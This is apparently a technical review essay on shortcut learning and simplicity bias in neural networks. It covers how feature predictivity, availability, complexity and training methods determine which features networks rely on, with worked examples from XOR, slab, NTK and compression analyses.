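Neither bit alone predicts XOR. When A is 1, XOR is 1 or 0 depending on B, and the same is true with A and B swapped. No weighted sum of the two can compute it either. Suppose the output is c + uA + vB, and it should be positive exactly when XOR is 1. Then c + u and c + v must both be positive, so their total, 2c + u + v, is positive too. But c and c + u + v must not be positive, and their total is also 2c + u + v, which is a contradiction. A network with a hidden layer can compute XOR by first computing "or" and "and", then subtracting "and" from "or".

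The researchers kept the predictivity of the XOR feature at 0.9 and varied the predictivity of the easy feature from 0.5 to 1. They trained a small fully connected network on 256 examples. To measure its reliance on one feature, they tested it on data in which the other feature carried no information. They therefore measured behaviour as well as decodability, unlike in the image experiments.

When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the network relied on XOR. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network shifted to it too early. At a predictivity of 0.8, it already relied more on the easy feature than on XOR, even though XOR was the better predictor.

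The two features err independently, so they disagree on 26 per cent of examples (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). The XOR feature is right in 69 per cent of those cases, so the best rule is always to follow it. This gives 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for following the easy feature.

Decodability before training also predicted this preference. In one set of runs, a decoder could recover the easy feature from the untrained network about 75 per cent of the time, but XOR only at chance. The easy feature had a predictivity of just 0.65 in these runs, yet the network still learned it first. Reliance on the easy feature rose early and then declined as the network learned XOR, much as the shortcut's contribution did in the linear model. But this reliance didn't fall to chance, and the network used XOR less than 80 per cent of the time.

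The result probably depends on the small training set. A tenth of the 256 examples contradict the XOR rule, so the network has limited evidence for a rule that shows up only in combinations of bits. More data might change the point at which it switches. Each condition also had only five runs.

### What was left of the ignored feature

The easy feature stayed fairly decodable from the last hidden layer even when it did not predict the label. The XOR feature was reliably decodable only when the behavioural tests showed that the network was using it. Hermann and Lampinen also tried decoders with a hidden layer and more training examples, but these did little better than the linear ones. So, at least in this network, the last hidden layer had lost most of the XOR feature, rather than encoding it in a form that linear decoders miss.

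Individual input bits were easier to decode, with about 80 per cent accuracy even for bits in the half of the string whose feature was unpredictive. So the network didn't completely erase irrelevant inputs, but a combination of them was hard to recover. This may be partly because errors compound. If a decoder gets each of two bits right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, the XOR computed from them is right only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

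Whether a network keeps an ignored feature therefore depends on the feature. It can keep imprecise information about component features while losing a feature that must be computed from them.

### Equal roles, unequal representations

In all these experiments the features compete to predict one label, so a feature may be weakly represented because the network doesn't need it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed this competition by giving each feature its own output. They trained the networks until every feature was predicted accurately, usually above 95 per cent on held-out data. The features were statistically independent, so the networks couldn't use one to predict another.

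They measured the share of a layer's variance that each feature explains. Let φ(I) be the layer's activations for input I, with their average subtracted, and f(I) the feature's value. A linear regression with weights W predicts the activations from the feature, and

R² = 1 − (average of ‖W f(I) − φ(I)‖²) / (average of ‖φ(I)‖²)

A probe works in the opposite direction, from activations to feature. A feature can thus be perfectly decodable and still explain very little variance.

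The network mentioned earlier, in which an easy feature took up far more of the variance than a hard one, used this set-up. The easy feature was a single bit, and the hard one was the XOR of four bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one.

Learning order explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can build XOR from "or" and "and", or from "A but not B" and "B but not A". The first pair produces the same hidden activations for the inputs 01 and 10, while the second does so for 00 and 11. Networks may mix such schemes, which spreads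 the feature's variance over several patterns. When the researchers counted the variance across every pattern of the relevant bits and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

The variance a feature explained depended on its frequency as well as its complexity. Features present in 10 per cent of examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, reported their answers one after another in this experiment. Features reported earlier generally explained more variance in the layer just before the output, although the task did not make them more important.

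However, the direction of the bias depends on the architecture, the images and the training method. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets trained on the same single-object images favoured shape, despite learning colour first and shape last. Adding other objects to the images shifted the ResNets back towards colour and texture. In small fully connected networks, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) could reverse the bias at the end of training with some optimisers, including the popular Adam.

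### Reading reliance off a representation

Ranking these networks' features by variance would be badly misleading. A common way to simplify a layer is to keep only its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. With two components left, one of the small networks was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components.

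Each feature still fully controlled its own output. By pushing the activations along the direction that separates a feature's two values, Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push because its two values lay closer together.

Decodability can also mislead, in brains as well as in artificial networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work in which researchers could use signals from much of the visual system to decode what people were seeing, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

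Results from a larger model, the language model Gemma-2-9B, give an idea of the size of the gap. Tiwari and colleagues took a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true, and split the activations into thousands of component directions. When they removed components that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to, 13 to 27 per cent of the model's true-or-false answers flipped. Removing the same number of components that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. These figures come from one probe on one model.

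Intervening on activations is the better test, but it can still miss features that a network uses. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on by first looking for strong signals, so they are likely to overlook weak ones. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effect of another. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues give an extreme example from cryptography, homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while they remain encrypted. Every step uses the information, but no simple decoder can find it. Such computation is too slow for many practical uses, and trained networks probably have little reason to adopt anything like it. But it shows that failing to decode a feature doesn't prove that a network ignores it.

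Both studies used small models and synthetic data, and most of their measurements were linear. The 2024 study found somewhat larger biases in deeper networks, so its results may not carry over unchanged to large ones. However, it cites a concurrent study by Fel and colleagues, which found that simpler features also tended to appear earlier in training and matter more to the decisions of networks trained on ImageNet. Rankings of particular features generalize less well. Texture was the least decodable feature before training in the 2020 images, while shape was the slowest to learn in the 2024 images, which had simpler textures and no rotation.

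Unequal representation also affects the new classifiers that people often train on top of an existing network. Lampinen and colleagues trained such classifiers on a label that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. When both features predicted the label weakly, the classifiers relied on them about equally. The better both features predicted the label, the more the classifiers relied on the easy one, although the underlying network had learned both.

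The linear model suggests why, since a feature's strength in the activations acts like its scale for the new classifier. When both features are unreliable, each carries information the other lacks, so the classifier benefits from using both. As they approach perfect predictivity, they become redundant, and redundant features contribute in proportion to the squares of their scales. With one feature accounting for half the variance and the other for a twentieth, the ratio of their contributions would be about ten to one.

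## Varying predictivity and availability separately

When a network prefers colour to shape, or one bit to an XOR, it is hard to tell how much easier the preferred feature was, because the experimenters didn't control its difficulty. The notion of strength in *Gradient Starvation* doesn't solve this problem because, as Hermann and colleagues point out, it mixes predictivity with availability. They built datasets that let the experimenter set each one independently, much as the 90 per cent agreement and the scale of 4 were separate choices in the three-feature model.

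### The recipe

Each example starts with a label y, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on yμ_s or yμ_c. The sign of z_c gives the right label unless noise has pushed the number across zero. Predictivity, the probability that y = sign(z), therefore depends only on the mean:

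ρ = ½[1 + erf(μ/√2)], or, solved for the mean, μ = √2 erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1)

where erf is the error function, which gives areas under the normal curve. A predictivity of 0.90 needs a mean of 1.28, 0.85 needs 1.04, and 0.5 needs a mean of zero. Within each class the two features' noise has a correlation of 0.6, so they tend to err on the same examples.

The network doesn't receive z_s and z_c directly. Each feature gets its own random direction w of length 1 in a space of 100 inputs, and the network sees the sum

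x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

The factor α is the feature's *amplification*. Raising α corresponds to making a signal larger or repeating it across more inputs. The second way to vary availability is *nesting*, in which the program passes a feature through a random network with η layers before adding it to the input. A trained network must in effect undo those layers to recover the feature. Neither operation changes how well the feature predicts the label.

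### Reliance beyond the optimum

Using the shortcut is not in itself a mistake here. The core feature is sometimes wrong, so the best classifier will often take some account of the shortcut too. Hermann and colleagues therefore define *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. To measure reliance, they test the network on 900 probes, a grid of 30 values of z_s by 30 values of z_c. If the network's answers ŷ are −1 or +1, their score amounts to

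reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|

A network that follows only the shortcut scores 1, one that follows only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses them equally scores 0.

For these data, the optimal classifier is linear discriminant analysis, which takes a weighted sum of z_s and z_c. With predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.90 for the core feature, the weights are proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c ≈ 0.27 and μ_c − 0.6μ_s ≈ 0.66, respectively. On the grid, this classifier has a reliance of about −0.67, so a network that used both features equally would have a shortcut bias of about 0.67. A network with a positive bias uses the shortcut more than is optimal, but it may still use the core feature more than the shortcut.

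### What the networks relied on

The core feature's predictivity stayed at 0.9, while the shortcut's ranged from just above 0.5 to 0.9. The standard network had a depth of eight, with 128 ReLUs per layer, and was trained on 3,200 examples with squared loss. Hermann and colleagues averaged most results over ten runs.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. The pattern also held when the noise correlation was 0.4 or 0.8.

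Next they set the shortcut's predictivity to 0.85, amplified it 64 times as much as the core feature, and varied the architecture. Deeper networks had a larger bias. In a separate comparison, with matched predictivities and an amplification ratio of 32, they changed the type of hidden unit in a two-layer network while keeping the same data and initial weights. ReLU and tanh units (tanh smoothly squashes its input into the range from −1 to 1) both produced a larger bias than linear units. Across a range of predictivities and ratios, networks with one hidden layer were also close to unbiased with linear units but not with ReLUs.

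Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When the two features had equal amplitude but the core feature was nested behind more layers, the networks favoured the shortcut. This result is an average of only three runs. It fits the earlier finding that networks prefer a feature they can read off linearly over the XOR of two bits. Here, the experimenters could also increase the difficulty one layer at a time.

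### An object's size as availability

Hermann and colleagues then turned the two numbers into pictures. Each picture, 224 pixels on a side, shows a circle and a square that don't overlap. The circle's colour encodes z_s and the square's encodes z_c. To make the shortcut more available, they enlarged the circle's area from 400 pixels to as many as 2,000, still only about 4 per cent of the picture.

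A ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of the ResNet-50 used on the Trifeature images) relied more on the circle's colour as the circle grew, even though both objects' colours had a predictivity of 0.9. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards it even at lower predictivities. The network probably had enough information about the square, since 400 pixels are more than enough to identify a colour. The larger object repeats its signal in more inputs, which is one of the effects that amplification represents. Hermann and colleagues suggest that one reason classifiers use backgrounds instead of the smaller object in front is that backgrounds also cover many pixels.

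### The neural tangent kernel

To explain the contrast between linear units and ReLUs, they use a standard tool, the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). A training step that corrects the output on one example also changes the outputs on other examples, because they share weights. The kernel k(x, x′) measures this influence as the dot product of the network's gradients with respect to its weights at the two inputs, ∇f(x)·∇f(x′). In the limit of a very wide network, the kernel stays constant during training, which makes the whole course of training solvable. The labels can be split into independent patterns, the kernel's *eigenfunctions*, each with an *eigenvalue* λ. Under squared loss, the error along each pattern decays as e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. In the three-feature model, the kernel is the dot product of the inputs, and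 the irrelevant feature's eigenvalue is the 16 in e^(−16t).

### A bias in ReLU networks but not in linear ones

Hermann and colleagues use the same measure to compare feature sensitivity in a two-layer linear network and a two-layer ReLU network. They take the trained function f, stretch the class means along one feature by a factor b, and calculate the function g that the kernel's original eigenfunctions would give after this change. The alignment γ is the normalized dot product of f and g, which equals 1 if they differ only in overall size. A network's sensitivity to a feature is the derivative of γ with respect to that feature's b, at b = 1. If the first derivatives don't distinguish the features, they compare the second derivatives, and so on.

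For the linear network there is nothing to find. Its kernel has a single eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, so stretching the means can change only the size of the output, and γ stays at 1. Every derivative is zero, whatever the availabilities. The ReLU network has two such eigenfunctions, and stretching changes their mixture. The first eight derivatives still don't separate the features, but the ninth does. The difference in sensitivity, feature 1 minus feature 2, is a positive quantity multiplied by

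a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is the availability (the amplification α under another name) and μ the mean that sets predictivity. So the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ. If the predictivities are equal, this is always the more available one.

For a core feature with a predictivity of 0.90 and a shortcut with 0.85, the means are about 1.28 and 1.04. The shortcut is favoured once a_s × 1.04 exceeds a_c × 1.28, or when it is about 1.24 times as available. At a ratio of 1.1 the core feature would still be ahead, since 1.1 × 1.04 is only 1.14. Weaker shortcuts need a larger advantage:

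| Shortcut's predictivity | Mean μ_s | Availability ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 5.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | no ratio is enough |

At the ratio of 64 used in the experiments, the rule would favour any shortcut with a predictivity above about 0.51.

### How far the approximations reach

The theorem assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer, so it doesn't explain why depth increases the bias. It also approximates a function in the ReLU kernel, h(u), by the simpler (815/3072)(1 + u)², where u is the cosine of the angle between two inputs. The approximation is fair, giving 0.27 instead of 0.32 at u = 0 and 1.06 instead of 1 at u = 1.

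The more serious assumption is that the noise around the class means is negligible. The conversion from means to predictivities uses a standard deviation of 1, but as the noise shrinks towards zero, both features predict the label perfectly. The threshold of 1.24 therefore comes from applying a formula derived without noise to features that are wrong 10 or 15 per cent of the time. Hermann and colleagues checked the approximations by fitting kernel models, including one with the exact ReLU kernel, to 50 examples, and the pattern matched. But the noise in that check had a standard deviation of 0.01 and the smallest mean was 0.1, so both features were almost always right. The check therefore provides little evidence about the range in which the experiments took place.

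The theorem also gives the direction of the bias but not its size. For two otherwise equal features, the definitions imply that doubling one feature's availability lowers the alignment from 1 to about 0.9999998. That change is far too small to show that a network would misclassify incongruent examples, so the evidence for a bias large enough to matter comes from the trained networks.

The choice of activation function can change which feature a network prefers. The paper's description of shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures is therefore too strong if it means that the preferred feature is always the same. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes networks trained on collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph, each of which predicted the label. Networks with ReLUs relied mostly on the simple digits, but activation functions optimized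 for the photographs shifted learning towards them. Accuracy on the photographs still fell short of what a network reached when it trained on unambiguous photographs, so the change did not completely prevent shortcut learning.

### Sooner but not more

The result for linear networks is consistent with the three-feature model, in which the amplified shortcut rose first. Shortcut bias concerns the trained network, and scale can affect how fast a network learns without affecting the function it finally learns. If a feature becomes 64 times as large, a linear network can produce the same outputs with a weight 64 times smaller. With noisy features and squared loss, the best function is therefore the same at every scale. A linear network would still look biased if someone stopped its training early.

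Redundant features are an exception. The kernel analysis gives the trained linear function as ½⟨Aμ, x⟩/‖Aμ‖², where A contains the two availabilities. In terms of the original features, each z has a weight proportional to a²μ, the squared-scale rule from the three-feature model. The rule applies here because the two features are redundant without noise. Hermann and colleagues still count this network as unbiased because their test holds the eigenfunction fixed while it stretches the means. Their conclusion about linear networks is sound for the noisy features in their experiments but does not extend to redundant ones.

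### Noise and the size of clusters

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) object to the assumption that noise is negligible. They observe that images in datasets such as Waterbirds cluster by shortcut, but are widely scattered within each cluster. They keep this scatter in their analysis and ask what a linear network learns when some clusters contain many more examples than others. In their theory, a "feature" is an eigenfunction of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For a linear network, each eigenfunction is a weighted sum of the inputs.

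In a simple example, the data form four clusters with centres at a distance of 1 from the origin. The left and right clusters hold 90 per cent of the examples and have opposite labels. The upper and lower clusters hold the other 10 per cent and also have opposite labels. The horizontal direction represents the shortcut. Lim and colleagues prove that each direction's eigenvalue is the noise variance plus a term for the clusters, which here is the share of examples along that direction. With a noise variance of 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the network learns the horizontal direction five times as fast as the vertical one.

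They also work out what remains after training. For centres at distance m, the final weight on a direction with share π is

w = πm/(σ² + πm²)

where σ² is the noise variance. In the example this gives 0.9/1.0 = 0.9 for the horizontal direction and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for the vertical. Without noise, both weights would be 1 and the imbalance in numbers would leave no trace. So a linear network can keep a lasting preference for the majority's feature, but only because the clusters are scattered.

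This is consistent with the finding of no bias in linear networks. The weights in the formula minimize the average squared error, so no linear function does better under that loss. Linear discriminant analysis, the baseline in the experiments with synthetic features, would draw essentially the same boundary, so the network's reliance on the shortcut beyond that baseline would be about zero. Lim and colleagues, however, measure the shortcut's total influence, including the part that the training data justify.

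Their analysis also shows that margin control has limits. They prove that under a very strong penalty, spectral decoupling leads a linear network to the same ratio of weights as squared loss, so the network still relies on the shortcut to some extent. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness proof by Puli and colleagues, which requires equal margins, because a linear model generally can't make all the margins equal when the clusters are scattered.

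### Availability as alignment with the kernel

For real datasets, where no one has set an amplification, Lim and colleagues propose to calculate availability from the network itself. Let g be the list of labels, −1 or +1, that a feature would assign to a sample of images, and K the kernel for those images. Then

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖²‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The score is high when g lies along the patterns the network learns fastest. If the kernel had just two eigenvalues, 4 and 3, a feature along the first pattern would score 4/5 = 0.8, one along the second 0.6, and an equal mixture 0.7. Their measure of predictivity, which they call predictability, is the average of y times g, or 2ρ − 1.

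They applied the measure to ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet while training them on Waterbirds and CelebA. They compared the true label with a "shortcut label" that they defined after looking at the network's predictions on the test set. On CelebA, the true label is whether the person has blonde hair, and the shortcut label is positive only if the photograph shows a blonde woman. The two labels match on 99.1 per cent of the training images.

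The shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels, and the networks' test predictions matched the shortcut labels slightly more often (about 95.3 versus 95.1 per cent on CelebA, and 83 versus 82 per cent on Waterbirds). The gaps in availability were also small. After 1,000 training steps with cross-entropy, the gap on CelebA averaged 0.020 over five runs, with a spread of 0.016. The gap was much clearer on coloured digits, at 0.098 with a spread of 0.013.

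This measure agrees well with the experimenter's notion of availability when the size of a feature varies. Lim and colleagues added a patch to the corner of handwritten digit images as a shortcut and enlarged it from one pixel to seven by seven. The patch's measured availability rose with its size, as expected if the measure tracks how much of the input carries the feature.

But alignment with the kernel depends on the data, the network and when it is measured, whereas amplification is set in the data independently of predictivity. In another test, the availability of a shortcut label rose when it matched the true label more often. So the measure doesn't separate availability from predictivity, which the synthetic recipe was designed to do. Pretraining also changes the measured availability. On pictures of dogs and cats with fur colour as the shortcut, the shortcut label had higher availability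 in a network without pretraining, and the network relied on the shortcut. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes dogs and cats, the true label had higher availability, and the network relied more on that label.

A feature with a larger eigenvalue also doesn't always have more influence in the end. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that moving a cluster's centre further out raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight, which follows from the formula for w when m is large.

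### Is availability measured or inferred?

Hermann and colleagues introduce availability as whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than a purely statistical account would predict. Taken literally, this could be called circular, since networks would then over-rely on available features by definition.

The synthetic experiments largely escape this objection. The experimenters set the amplification, the nesting or the size of the circle before training, and the networks could have ignored the change. Linear networks mostly ignored amplification, so a feature can be 64 times as large as another without such a network preferring it. The experiments show how particular properties of the input affect which features particular kinds of network rely on. These properties are all called "availability", but they don't yet have a common unit. The theory doesn't specify how many layers of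 nesting would cancel a 64-fold amplification, so it can't be used to predict which feature a network will prefer when one is large but nested and the other is small but explicit.

With natural images, Hermann and colleagues infer a feature's availability from the network's preference for it, rather than the reverse. They trained networks to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity's face "attractive", with smiling as the second feature. As smiling became more predictive in training, accuracy on incongruent faces fell much more than it would have for an optimal classifier. They conclude that smiling must be more available, because predictivity can't explain the result. Since the preference is the only evidence for this availability, the term only labels what predictivity leaves unexplained. Their evidence is stronger for images of birds, where they also altered the backgrounds and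 found that reliance changed.

The kernel measure falls somewhere in between. Its formula doesn't include the network's predictions, but Lim and colleagues used those predictions to choose the shortcut labels, and then calculated availability during training. A finite-width network's kernel changes as the network trains. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, found that in small networks trained on modular addition, the top eigenfunctions of the kernel after training line up with known features of the solution. A high availability score late in training may therefore reflect what the network has already learned rather than predict what it will learn.

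Still, the measure can disagree with the network's behaviour, which a circular measure could not. Lim and colleagues found such a case when they shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40 per cent and trained a new ResNet-18. The label given by the background alone had lower availability than the true label throughout, yet the network's test predictions ended up closer to the background label. The network had first learned to predict "landbird" for every picture, since landbirds made up 78 per cent of the images, and the true label was closer to that constant prediction than the background label was. The most available pattern was therefore a third one, which they had not measured.

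Researchers can fix this by choosing the candidate features and calculating their alignment before the first training step, when the kernel can't yet reflect what the network will learn from the new labels. Decodability in the untrained network, which Hermann and Lampinen used for shape, colour and texture, can also be measured before training. Either measure of availability would then be a prediction that results from the trained network could contradict.

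## A simple cue against a complex rule

Amplifying a feature makes it easier to use, while nesting it in a random network or complicating the boundary between its classes makes it harder. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) complicated the boundary and found networks that were invariant to dozens of features, each of which predicted the label perfectly.

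### Slabs

In Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, each feature is a single number. For a *linear* feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. For a *k-slab* feature, the two classes alternate over k intervals, so a 5-slab feature needs four thresholds. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier's boundary needs to be as accurate as the feature allows. This number depends only on the data, so they could rank the features before seeing which ones a network preferred.

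One dataset combined a linear feature with 49 five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To measure how much a network relied on a feature, Shah and colleagues randomised it in the test data by replacing each of its values with one from a random example. This breaks the feature's link with the label but keeps its values realistic.

Randomising the linear feature left the networks unable to separate the classes at all, but they still separated them perfectly when all 49 slab features were randomised at once. The distribution of their outputs also stayed essentially the same, even though each slab feature now pointed to the wrong class about half the time. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. A wider network ignored even 249 slab features in favour of one linear feature.

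These networks could learn the slabs. Without the linear feature, they reached 100 per cent accuracy with the same number of examples.

### Digits joined to photographs

Shah and colleagues then built images by joining a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired zeros with cars and the other paired ones with trucks. They trained four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, on 50,000 of these images. All four reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the digit. Randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising the photographs had no effect. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it was trained on the photographs alone.

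The test compares distributions of outputs, so it could miss a response to the photograph that is unrelated to its class. But it does rule out any substantial use of the photograph to tell a car from a truck.

It also can't show what happened to the photograph inside the network. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeats the experiment with a similar set of joined images and again finds that the network relies mainly on the digits. Its results tentatively suggest that training also makes the network lose the random features it started with, which would be suppression as well as disuse.

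### A cue that is sometimes wrong

The features so far were redundant. In another dataset, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative in a tenth of examples, which lowered its predictive accuracy to 95 per cent, while the competing 7-slab features remained fully predictive.

Networks with one or two hidden layers scored 94 to 95 per cent on new examples, and about 50 per cent when the linear feature was randomised. They would have scored 100 per cent if the linear feature had been absent. Their training accuracy was at least 98 per cent, so they presumably memorised most of the examples that the linear feature couldn't classify. Shah and colleagues searched over step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and the best networks still relied on the linear feature.

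Two common remedies also failed on the synthetic data. Averaging several independently trained networks didn't help, because each one ignored the slabs. Networks still ignored the slabs after *adversarial training*, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors.

### An XOR rule with an added cue

Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer prefers a linear feature to a 3-slab feature, but in their theorem both features are always right. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar allow exceptions to the simple cue. Each input is a list of d values, all −1 or +1. The label is

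y = −x₁x₂

which is +1 exactly when the first two values differ, so the core feature is their XOR. The third value, x₃, is the cue. It equals y except in a share λ of the examples. The other d − 3 values are coin tosses.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs. Each hidden unit has input weights w and an output weight a, and the network's output is the average of a·ReLU(w·x) over the units. Four units are enough for the XOR rule. Two raise the output when x₁ and x₂ differ, and the other two lower it when x₁ and x₂ match. Both layers train together on cross-entropy, with a fresh batch of examples at every step.

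A unit can use the cue to lower the loss only if its weight on x₃ has the same sign as its output weight. About half the units start with mismatched signs, and a very short phase at the start of training flips the sign of their weights on x₃.

The cue weights then grow exponentially. At each step, a unit's cue weight grows by roughly

η(|w₃| + θ)

where η is the step size and θ the initial size of the unit's weights. The part of the unit that computes XOR also grows in proportion to itself, but its equivalent of the θ term is smaller by a factor of about √d. Neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the label alone, so a unit is pushed towards XOR only insofar as it already responds to the right combination of the two. At this stage the cue doesn't hold XOR back; it simply has a large head start. By the end of the phase, the network's answer is x₃ on almost every input.

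In the last and longest phase, the cue does suppress XOR. Congruent examples now have a margin of about γ and incongruent ones about −γ, where γ is the average squared cue weight. The cue weight changes at each step by roughly

ηw₃(1 − λ − ψ(γ)), with ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

Here ψ(γ) is the probability the network assigns to the label the cue indicates. As γ grows, the cue's growth slows, but the growth rate of the XOR part falls roughly as e^(−γ). This is a nonlinear case of gradient starvation.

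According to the main theorem, the network's accuracy at the end of this phase is close to 1 on congruent examples and close to 0 on incongruent ones, with high probability when d is large. By then, the network has trained on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the cue.

The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of exceptions must shrink towards zero as the number of inputs, d, grows. It covers nearly perfect cues, but not a cue that stays 90 per cent accurate as d grows. It also doesn't prove that the cue would still dominate after much longer training.

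### When exceptions are common enough

The equation for the cue weight suggests what happens with a fixed share of exceptions. The cue stops growing when ψ(γ) = 1 − λ, or at

γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

At this point the network's confidence in the cue equals the cue's accuracy, for example 90 per cent when λ = 0.1. The incongruent examples still have large errors, so the XOR part can keep growing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse this in an idealised model of a single hidden unit. Once the cue has reached its ceiling, the XOR part grows at a rate R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ* and overtakes the cue after a time of about ln(√γ*/w₀)/R, where w₀ is its starting size. With w₀ = 0.001, the formula gives:

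| Share of exceptions λ | Ceiling γ* | Time until XOR overtakes the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 84 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 571 |

Time is again the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.05 the first delay is about 370 steps and the last about 11,400.

The evidence for whole networks comes from simulations with 100 inputs. When exceptions were common enough, the networks learned XOR and classified incongruent examples correctly. Some hidden units computed XOR, while others kept responding to the cue, x₃.

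### When a complex rule pays for itself

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask how much data a network needs before it switches, instead of how much training. They compare learning to sending a list of labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting the labels, which takes L bits, and then send whatever the rule leaves uncertain. A label to which the rule gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. For N examples, the expected total is

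L + N × (average of −log₂ p)

Suppose a cue takes 50 bits to describe and predicts the label correctly 90 per cent of the time. Each label then takes another 0.469 bits on average to encode (0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322). Suppose also that a complex rule takes 2,000 bits to describe but is always right, so the labels need no extra bits. Sending the labels without any rule takes one bit each.

| Examples | No rule | Cue | Complex rule |
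|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **50** | 73 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | **519** | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,740 | **2,000** |

With very few examples, sending the labels as they are, which corresponds to memorising them, takes the fewest bits. Using the cue takes the fewest from about 94 examples, and using the complex rule does from about 4,160 (1,950/0.469). The switch to the complex rule would come at about 24,100 examples if the cue were right 99 per cent of the time, and never if the cue were perfect.

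To estimate a feature's description length, Marty and colleagues train networks on ever larger datasets in which only that feature is informative. They add up the extra bits needed to encode the labels before the network has fully learned the feature. A feature is therefore simple if a network can learn it from few examples, which makes description length a measure of availability in bits. Each feature is measured separately, so when features compete, a network may still rely on the one with the longer description length.

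A test of the account used handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was at least 5. In one condition, the digit's shape always predicted the label and its colour predicted it 75 per cent of the time. Small fully connected networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many. Across all conditions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

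The formula directly implies that an ideal compressor would switch. Experiments have found that networks switch at about the same point, but so far only with small networks and simple images. Real networks also switched gradually, since they could combine features, while the theory considers only rules that each use a separate set of features.

This account may explain why Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the slabs even when the cue was sometimes uninformative. The cue left one bit of uncertainty in a tenth of the examples, or 0.1 bits per label on average. Suppose a network needs N₀ examples to learn the slabs without the cue and can only guess until then. The slabs' description length is then about N₀ bits, so learning them shortens the total description only after about 10N₀ examples. The networks had enough data to learn the slabs, but perhaps too little to rely on them instead of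 the cue. In the XOR theorem, too, the amount of data that is enough without the cue is not enough with it.

### Weight decay and gradient noise

Two other papers from 2026 attribute the switch to the training method. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, attribute it to weight decay. They assume that a network can fit its training data either with a shortcut and large weights or with the core feature and smaller ones, and that it finds the shortcut first. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights, and the switch takes a number of steps proportional to

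(1/ηλ) ln(V_shortcut/V_core)

where λ now stands for the strength of weight decay and each V is a sum of squared weights. With a step size of 0.001, a decay strength of 0.1 and a tenfold difference between the two sums, this gives about 23,000 steps, up to a constant factor.

The proof depends on the shortcut needing the larger weights. Truong and Truong support this assumption with a general argument, but they justify their other assumption, that the network finds the shortcut first, by stating that the shortcut has the *smaller* weights. In the margin argument of Puli and colleagues, the shortcut also needed a smaller sum of squared weights than the core feature. If the shortcut does have the smaller weights, weight decay would favour it.

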